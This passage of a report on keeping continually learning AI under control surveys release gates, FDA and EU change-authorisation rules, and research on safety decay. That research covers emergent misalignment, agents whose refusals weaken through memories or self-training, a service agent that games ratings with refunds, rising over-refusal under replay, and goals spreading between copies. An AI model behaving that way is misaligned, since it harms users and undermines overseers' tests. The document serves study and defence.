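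This result is compatible with Scrivens's theorem. Wu and colleagues prove that under such a budget, a gate eventually stops accepting updates if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one attempt can favour an update. If the evidence per attempt can keep getting stronger, that proof no longer applies. So the practical obstacle for most gates is the effort of gathering evidence, and Scrivens's case against classifiers is strongest where testing takes a lot of effort and updates are frequent.

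A strict budget can also block useful learning. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, where most real improvements were small, testing each update at the 5% level led to a false acceptance in about 4% of runs. A strict budget cut that to 0.15%, but it also cut the number of improvements accepted per run from 1.3 to 0.3. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of updates that made no difference, not harmful ones. Scrivens's division into safe and unsafe also doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones. It puts a version of the assistant that misses slightly more emergencies than the clinic allows in the same category as one that misses half of them, although the clinic could tolerate the first for a day while it arranged a replacement.

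The hardest premise to satisfy is that the safety test measures what people care about. In an experiment with the language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted an updated model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. A model could easily meet that standard and still give dangerous medical advice.

Scrivens's largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, using a small LoRA add-on. With a safety test of ten hostile prompts, the model passed all 42 full checks. When he repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and its final version also failed. He takes this as evidence that the ball works with any safety test. But he had calculated the ball's radius from a margin of 1.0, the full score on the ten prompts, and in the repeat he counted a score of 0.98 as unsafe. By that standard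 the margin was much smaller, so he should have used a smaller ball.

Both papers are by a single author, and the experiments are small. For language models, his verifier is currently just a low-compute way to decide when to rerun the full safety test, whose errors can add up like those of any other gate.

Proofs are more practical for the software around a model, which is much simpler than the model itself. A gate is useless if an update can take effect without passing through it, so Wu and colleagues require that no update can alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the error budget. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a program that checks every state of a simplified model of the software for a similar property, that the system cannot bypass its safety controls. The property held through six further releases, and the program detected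 failures in versions that were deliberately broken. The clinic's vendor could use the same approach to prove that the nightly job cannot replace the live assistant before the morning test finishes, even though nobody can yet prove that the new assistant will recognise a heart attack.

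## Authorising changes in advance: adaptive medical devices and the EU AI Act

An update gate checks an update after it has been made. Medical-device regulators have developed a different approach, in which a company describes its future updates and the tests they must pass before the product goes on sale. If the regulator accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without applying again. On this view, people control a change if they specified its type, test and limits in advance.

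### Why learning software did not fit the rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally reviewed each version of a device once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same in use, and a company that wants to change a device after release generally has to file again. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). Higher-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

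In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. In it, the agency acknowledged that its traditional rules were not designed for software that keeps learning, and that many companies would need a new review whenever they retrained a model on new data. If the FDA treated the clinic's assistant as a medical device, the vendor might have to file an application every morning. Reviews take months, so the assistant would be dozens of versions ahead by the time the agency cleared one.

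The FDA calls an algorithm locked if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one reading in March and another in April. These definitions are older than today's chatbots and don't fit them well. A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question even though its weights are fixed, and a model with persistent memory changes with use even though nobody retrains it.

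The discussion paper also separates learning, when the algorithm works out a change, from updating, when the changed version goes into use. Any test of the change has to happen between the two. The clinic's vendor has a few hours for this, but a model that adjusts its weights during a task leaves almost no time for testing.

The FDA proposed a solution, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). It warned that it might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them in December 2022. Under Section 515C of the US device law, the agency can authorise a plan together with a device, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The version reissued under the same title in August 2025 covers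 what a plan must contain, how the agency will review it, and which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Between 2019 and 2024, the FDA became more restrictive about what a plan may cover. In the discussion paper, it considered changes to what a product claims to do, for example from helping a doctor diagnose a disease to making the definitive diagnosis. Under the final guidance, planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects that most changes to a device's approved uses would be hard for it to judge in advance.

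### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. A company might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same type, to support another manufacturer's scanner, or to improve performance for a group of patients on whom it previously had too little data. The company also has to say how often it expects to update the device.

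The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers how the company will collect and label new data, which events trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will hear about an update. The FDA recommends that the company keep test data away from its developers and explain how it will stop them from learning too much about data it uses repeatedly. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the current version, which guards against bio-creep. These recommendations address the same problems as the update gates in the previous section.

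The company writes the impact assessment before any of the changes exist. In it, the company weighs the expected benefits and risks of each change, and predicts how the changes will affect one another and what will happen if it makes all of them.

An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The law also prevents gradual drift from one product to the next. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions made under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

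### An alarm for intensive care

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the company may release the new version if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes that the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

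The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity was 90% and the margin is three percentage points, so the company has to show that the new sensitivity is above 87%. In a test on 1,000 recorded episodes, the retrained model detects 895, or 89.5%. If the original 90% is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%, so the model passes. If it had detected 89.5% of only 200 episodes, the interval would start at about 85.3% and the model would fail.

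If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the company can release the update. It changes the label, tells users and keeps the evidence in its own records, but does not submit a new application. Because the plan measures the margin from the original device, successive updates cannot each lose another three points.

In a second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this ability but would need a new application to do so, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The agency learns of the change through the company's new claim. If a retrained model met all the plan's criteria and also gained an ability that nobody noticed or advertised, the company could release it under the plan.

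If the retrained model's sensitivity is only 84%, the company must record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a damaged test file. This exception needs careful policing because each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass.

A company can also break its plan by making a planned change but testing it differently. In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as agreed, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in the protocol. The change would then need a new application, even if the results were excellent.

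### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers changes that software makes without a human decision, which the FDA calls continuous learning. A plan may allow yearly or continuous updates. It may also let devices in different hospitals change in different ways, as long as the company explains which local conditions justify the differences.

For automatic updates, though, the agency promises only to consider such plans. It notes that they are more complex and suggests that companies limit how far the updates can go. In a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials strongly encouraged companies to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying. They also confirmed that the guidance applies to generative AI, although it contains no recommendations specific to that technology. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial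 resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

The clinic's vendor would struggle to get its present arrangement authorised, because "fine-tune on whatever the staff correct" is not a specific change and receptionists' corrections are a poor reference standard for emergencies. A narrower plan would have a better chance. It could let the assistant change the length and tone of its replies every night but freeze the model that decides which messages are urgent. Each new version would also have to tell every test patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

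### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

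Other counts differ, but on all of them plans are still the exception. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, of which the FDA had cleared 22 in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, not 15, so the two radiology counts cannot both be right. Poor records may explain part of the difference. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand.

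Most of the changes in the radiology plans involved retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or optimising the algorithm. The public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or drift thresholds that would trigger retraining. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four publicly reported for 72% of the plans they studied. The full plans may contain more than the summaries, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device usually cannot check.

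An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a company uses a plan in practice. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to show that, for particular groups of patients, the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version. But Fibresolve is a locked device, so it did not learn from patients while in use. Its developers retrained it, tested it and released a new version.

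When the final guidance appeared in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked. There is still no well-documented case of an authorised device that retrains a large model on data from the patients it is used on, but some devices adapt in narrower ways. The iLet, an insulin-dosing system that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the user's weight and keeps adjusting its doses to that person's needs. Its procedure for doing this is fixed, so it is much easier to review in advance than open-ended training of a neural network.

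Companies have also tried to avoid repeated reviews altogether. In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain diagnostic and triage software from some 510(k) applications. The agency refused in April 2026 for reasons that included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It suggested that manufacturers use PCCPs to achieve some of the same aims, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

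### Japan and the UK

Japan has had a similar scheme, known as IDATEN, since 2020. The authorities confirm a company's plan for future changes, and the company then notifies them of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. In the US, by contrast, a company with a 510(k) clearance only has to document planned changes in its own records.

The UK's medical regulator, the MHRA, named its project on adaptive AI "Ship of Theseus", after the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change plans. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, these principles require companies to define planned changes clearly and in a way that others can verify. Unlike the US statute, the principles do not themselves exempt anyone from a review.

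### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to many products besides medical devices. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and the change either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

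*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description has to be. One provider might list every test and threshold, while another might write that its system "will improve as it learns from users", which would not limit any changes. EU medical-device law also has no direct equivalent of substantial modification. For many high-risk uses outside medical devices, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that writes the plan may be the only one to check it before release. In the US, by contrast, the FDA must authorise the plan.

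The Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the clinic's assistant wrongly treats some patients' symptoms as routine. The nurses never see those messages, so they never correct the mistake, and that night's training data contain no sign of it. The rule would require the vendor to address this, but it sets no measure of success.

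None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The first were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

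### When a changed model gets a new provider

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as large language models. A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider with duties of its own. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

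Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, and a third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. If the clinic's vendor fine-tuned such a model on a million tokens every night, each night would take about $4.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Even if the Commission added all the nights together, the vendor would need 5 million of them, or nearly 14,000 years, to reach the threshold. The test may be a reasonable way to decide who has to write documentation, but it would miss nearly all the changes that matter to the clinic.

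If the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission generally treats the result as the same model. A company that released an update every five hours would therefore legally have one model, and its duties would continue as the model changed. This approach avoids a new registration for each update, but it leaves open which versions someone has to test.

### What fixing a change in advance adds

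The definition behind these rules can be stated more exactly. Let $K$ be the kinds of change that the plan allows, $T$ the test and $B$ the set of systems within the agreed limits. An update from $f_t$ to $f_{t+1}$ is controlled if

$$(f_t \to f_{t+1}) \in K, \qquad T(f_{t+1}, f_t, f_0) = \text{pass}, \qquad f_{t+1} \in B$$

and if the company fixed $K$, $T$ and $B$ before it made the update. A drift bound needs only $B$, and an update gate only $T$. Fixing everything in advance also stops a company from choosing an easier test once it has seen the results, much as scientists register an analysis before they collect their data.

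How well the plan protects patients depends on what it tests. In the example where the assistant gradually stops telling patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, the faulty updates will fail if the plan includes a test for that advice. But if the plan tests only whether urgent messages reach a nurse, every update may comply with it while the replies become dangerous.

### Learning that nobody can list

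A plan can list only foreseeable changes, but people often want a general-purpose assistant to learn because they cannot foresee what they will need. An office assistant might learn a new accounting program one week and a client's contract terms the next. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes does not suit such a product, and a list broad enough to cover whatever the assistant might learn would not limit how it changes.

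Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would weaken several kinds of regulation. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A model below that threshold could later gain dangerous abilities through use. An audit before release would not reveal what a model later learned in a drug company's laboratory. Regulating the developer's internal practices would also become less effective if important changes happened after the model had left the developer's control.

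Responsibility could also become hard to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the product for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may understand the model least. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, so the agent might become the provider. But it is unclear whether merely using a product that retrains itself counts as "making" a modification.

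Regulators could authorise the learning process instead of each result. The FDA's suggested boundaries for automatic updates work this way, and Wilf-Townsend thinks regulators may want to control how developers allow their models to change. This works well for a device like the iLet, which adjusts doses for one purpose and can measure the effect on blood sugar. It works less well for an office assistant, because nobody has tests for everything it might learn to do.

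Others put more weight on oversight after release. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the FDA's efforts to supervise devices throughout their lives, including 2025 draft guidance that discusses plans for detecting data drift. Monitoring can reveal problems the plan's authors missed, but only after the update has reached patients. The FDA cited the limits of monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's request. If every user had a different version, regulators might also want to monitor each one, which Wilf-Townsend warns could raise serious privacy concerns.

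Regulators can also accept the objection and require a new authorisation for any change that nobody could describe in advance, as the FDA would for the intensive-care software that learned to predict instability. This delays changes, but the delay may be smaller than it seems for systems with a narrow task. At the children's hospital in Perth, retraining the same model on newer records of the same kind was enough to make its predictions much more accurate, and a company could describe that change in a plan in a few pages. For a general-purpose agent, the same rule would block most of the learning that people want from it, unless its developer were willing to test each new ability and get it authorised separately.

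## Whether safety behaviour survives further learning

If nobody can list everything a general-purpose assistant will learn, its developer can at least list what it must not lose. On this definition, people control a learning system if certain named safety behaviours, such as refusing to help with a crime, persist through every permitted update. With $r_b(f)$ for how often version $f$ shows behaviour $b$ on a fixed set of tests, the requirement is

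$$r_b(f_t) \ge r_b(f_0) - \varepsilon_b \quad \text{for every named } b \text{ and every } t$$

The clinic's list might include passing urgent messages to a nurse, telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance, and refusing to reveal another patient's records. It should also include answering harmless questions, or an assistant that refused everything could pass.

### Catastrophic forgetting

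A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses much of its skill at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same weights, and the loss for the new task contains nothing about the old one. Preventing all change would prevent learning too, so every method has to trade stability against plasticity, the ability to learn. (Some networks also gradually lose that ability, a separate problem called loss of plasticity.)

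Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat a model's safety training as the old task and a customer's fine-tuning as the new one. One of the methods they adapt is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after safety training, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the safety task is to that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its safety-trained value, more strongly when $F_i$ is larger.

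Suppose the advice to call an ambulance depends heavily on one weight ($F_1 = 10$) and very little on another ($F_2 = 0.1$). Both start at zero, and brief replies require the two weights to add to 1. Ordinary training, with half the squared error as the loss, moves each weight to 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights settle at about 0.009 and 0.90, so the assistant gets 91% of the way to brevity while the important weight barely moves. With $\lambda = 100$, it gets only 9% of the way.

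The method does well here because changing a harmless weight can produce most of the desired brevity. If brevity depended on the first weight alone, the assistant would get only 9% of the way there even with $\lambda = 1$. The vendor also has to calculate $F$ from examples of safe behaviour, so the penalty may not protect a behaviour that those examples leave out.

### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

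In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a safety-trained language model more willing to carry out harmful requests. The effect still appeared in 2026, when *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained several models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics problems also weakened safety substantially, though less than training on harmful examples.

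The order of the tasks also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Both models ended up less safe than they began, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in leading systems.

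A model that stops refusing harmful requests after further training may still recognise them as harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal in models that process speech but left their detection of harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for text models, in which harmless training disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. If so, developers may be able to restore refusals with little training, because they only have to repair that mechanism.

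### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad examples in one area can change its behaviour in others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), later work produced the same effect with data about medicine, finance and extreme sports.

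The bad examples can be a small part of the data. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues mixed wrong medical advice into a clean set of general instructions. They then measured how often four models fine-tuned on this mixture made statements under pressure that contradicted their own beliefs. With 1% bad data, this rate rose by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 24 for Seed-OSS-36B. Both increases are relative to the model before any fine-tuning, so they include any effect of the clean data.

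*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how stable models' answers were when they were asked the same questions repeatedly while playing a given character. Stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the damage came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A vendor that sees a quick recovery should therefore check whether the training has changed only the style of the answers.

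At the clinic, the closest equivalent to bad data is a receptionist's correction that contains a plausible medical error. Liu and colleagues found that subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. Reviewers are also most likely to miss subtle errors.

### Four routes to "misevolution"

In the experiments above, people chose the training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that learn from experience they gather themselves. They define misevolution as changes from this learning that lead to unintended harm, and they looked for it in agents' models, memories, tools and workflows.

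Researchers tested systems before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and then solves them. Safety fell in every model that trained on data it had generated. Tests every ten steps during a 200-step training run showed a gradual decline. An agent that learned to operate a computer began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and lost its caution about phishing sites.

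The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its weights never changed. It then received requests for malicious programs, first without the strategies and then with them in its context window. With the strategies, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

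A customer-service agent failed more suddenly. It dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored what happened, and the researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable through round 50, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between those two tests and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries make a coarse test, but the lack of any earlier sign of trouble is a warning for anyone who relies on trends.

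Shao and colleagues tested how safely agents make and reuse tools by giving them 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a program to unpack an archive, then received another archive that might contain a malicious file path, which a program without safeguards would follow. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, because the stored tool was flawed or they used it without the necessary checks. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

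The workflow experiment used a program called AFlow to rearrange the steps a coding agent follows so that it would solve more programming problems. After 20 rounds, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%. The new workflow produced three answers and chose one of them. This looked harmless, but the workflow tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

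The tool tests support a different conclusion from the others because they include no comparison with agents that write a new tool for every task. They show that a stored flaw can cause harm later, but not that storing tools makes an agent less careful.

### Memories of harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents carried out more harmful tasks because of the content of their memories, not because the memories made their context longer. Longer context was also a possible explanation for the fall in the coding agent's refusals, since the strategies had added to its context. The researchers let agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households, then gave them harmful tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks without memories, 51% with them,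 and 38% when the memories were replaced with an equal length of extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the relevant memories described how to get something done, and none described when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe. In a minority of cases, the memory had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. Some of the apparent loss of safety was therefore a gain in competence, and an agent that is safe only because it fails at tasks will become less safe as it learns to complete them.

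### The same tests on newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 models available in early 2026. In the memory test, each agent received a history of past cases and ratings, then a new request. In the tool test, the agent came across a software project with hidden malicious code. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for six of the models. The memory test figures are averages over sales, service, medicine and finance. The "reminder" columns show the results with a safety instruction added to the prompt.

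| Model | No history | With history | History and reminder | Malicious project | Malicious project and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 84% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 95% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3-max | 12.5% | 72.5% | 70% | 94% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 87% |

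Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show that a misleading history does not always corrupt an agent. But the same model accepted most of the malicious projects, and harmless memories made it less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A good result for one way a system can change is weak evidence about the others, so a developer who claims that safety behaviour persists has to test each of them.

The memory test has only 40 cases, and the researchers designed the histories. It measures how agents respond to a misleading history, not how often one would arise in real use. For tools, Liu and colleagues report that no model was unsafe before it could evolve, but this is true almost by definition because the test counts only failures that involve a stored tool or an adopted project.

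### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is replay, which mixes safety examples into each round of training. Relatively few can be enough. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, adding 3,000 safety examples to 60,000 chemistry examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 2%.

Replay can also make a model refuse too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to every 5,000 training examples for the new task. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with answers. On Mistral, harmful requests succeeded 51.1 percentage points less often than on the original model, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53.4 points. At the clinic, a parent who asked how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler might get no answer.

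They compared this with distillation, which also uses stored examples but trains the model to match its earlier self instead of a model answer. Alssum and colleagues write the loss as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

where $x$ is a stored example, $z$ the scores that the safety-trained model gave each possible next token, and $f_\theta(x)$ the scores that the current model gives. On Mistral, distillation left harmful requests 5.4 points less successful than in the original model, and raised unnecessary refusals by only 5.1 points. It suits the definition well because it aims to keep behaviour as it was, though it will also preserve the original model's mistakes. Alssum and colleagues found that distillation protected safety better than elastic weight consolidation and their other methods, while the models still learned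 their new tasks.

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, scores on the new tasks hardly changed even when unnecessary refusals rose steeply, so a vendor that looked only at those scores would have missed the problem. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point that evidence of a system's capability does not show that it is safe.

Another defence restricts the direction of each update. Let $g$ be the gradient for the new task and $g_s$ the gradient for stored safety examples. If they conflict, meaning that $g \cdot g_s$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

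$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

For example, if $g = (3, -2)$ and $g_s = (0, 1)$, the update uses $(3, 0)$. To a first approximation, a small enough step then leaves the loss on the stored examples unchanged, but a larger step may change it. This method slows learning where the new task conflicts with safety. *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure involved in refusals in a similar way. In training on mathematics, it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA and achieved competitive mathematics scores.

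The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that developers could also check that internal structure directly, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results are discouraging. They tracked the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal values that separates harmful from harmless requests. On Mistral, replay changed this direction more than distillation did, yet the model complied with fewer harmful requests. On Llama, most refusals after replay survived even when the researchers deleted the direction. A monitor that tracked only the refusal direction could raise an alarm about a model that had become stricter.

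Some AI safety researchers propose repeated character training, which means regularly retraining a model on its intended values and manner, perhaps every day before the updated version goes live. There is little evidence on how well this would work. In the closest test, Shao and colleagues added a short round of safety training after self-training, which raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models that had learned their values from the start of training still scored best on values after further training on chemistry, but their refusals held up no better than other models'.

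For agents that learn through memory, developers can filter what the agent stores or uses. The simplest method is to tell the agent to treat memories as references instead of rules, which raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Storing refusals alongside successes helped more in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool for correcting misleading memories before they answered. The memories were mostly accurate but left out a warning or turned one success into a general rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 67% of first-round cases, compared with 46% when it had safety instructions and 19% when it had the tool. The agents could also search the web in this test, so the tool alone may not explain the improvement. When simulated users praised risky advice, the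 rate rose to 30% by the third round with the tool, compared with 80% without it. Most models also became worse at spotting misleading memories over successive rounds.

A badly designed memory filter can make a system less safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that if a system keeps the memories most useful for completing tasks, it will gradually lose those that matter for safety. A note such as "never send records to an unverified address" rarely helps the clinic's assistant finish a job, so a filter that ranks notes by success would eventually delete it. The vendor could exempt such notes from deletion if it knew which ones they were.

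### How goals might shift

A system could still refuse every request on a refusal test but start pursuing a goal its developer never intended. AI safety researchers have described several ways this might happen after release, some better supported by evidence than others.

The best-supported concern is that deployment rewards the wrong things. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but a model that learns on the job is trained by whatever the job rewards. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds is one example. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained assistants on conversations that simulated users had rated highly, and the assistants that learned from biased users became more dishonest than those that learned from ordinary ones. Both experiments show a change in behaviour, but they do not show that the system has a new goal it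 pursues across many situations. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits become stronger over repeated cycles of training on a model's own outputs, and found that they mostly do not.

Reflection could also change an agent's safety behaviour, though this is more speculative. An agent that plans a long project has to evaluate whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and it might start to evaluate its main goals in the same way. It could then replace a collection of ordinary moral rules with one simple principle that has extreme consequences. An agent with persistent memory could store such conclusions and act on them for months. But agents may reflect only on their methods, or the effects of their original training may persist even when they evaluate their goals. No experiment has yet shown a deployed system changing its goals in this way.

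Goals might also spread from one copy of a system to others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that ambitious long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because an agent that has one gains from recruiting other copies. Such a goal might first arise in rare situations that occur only in real use, so tests before release would not reveal it. It could then spread through shared files, the internet and, in future, shared memories or weight updates.

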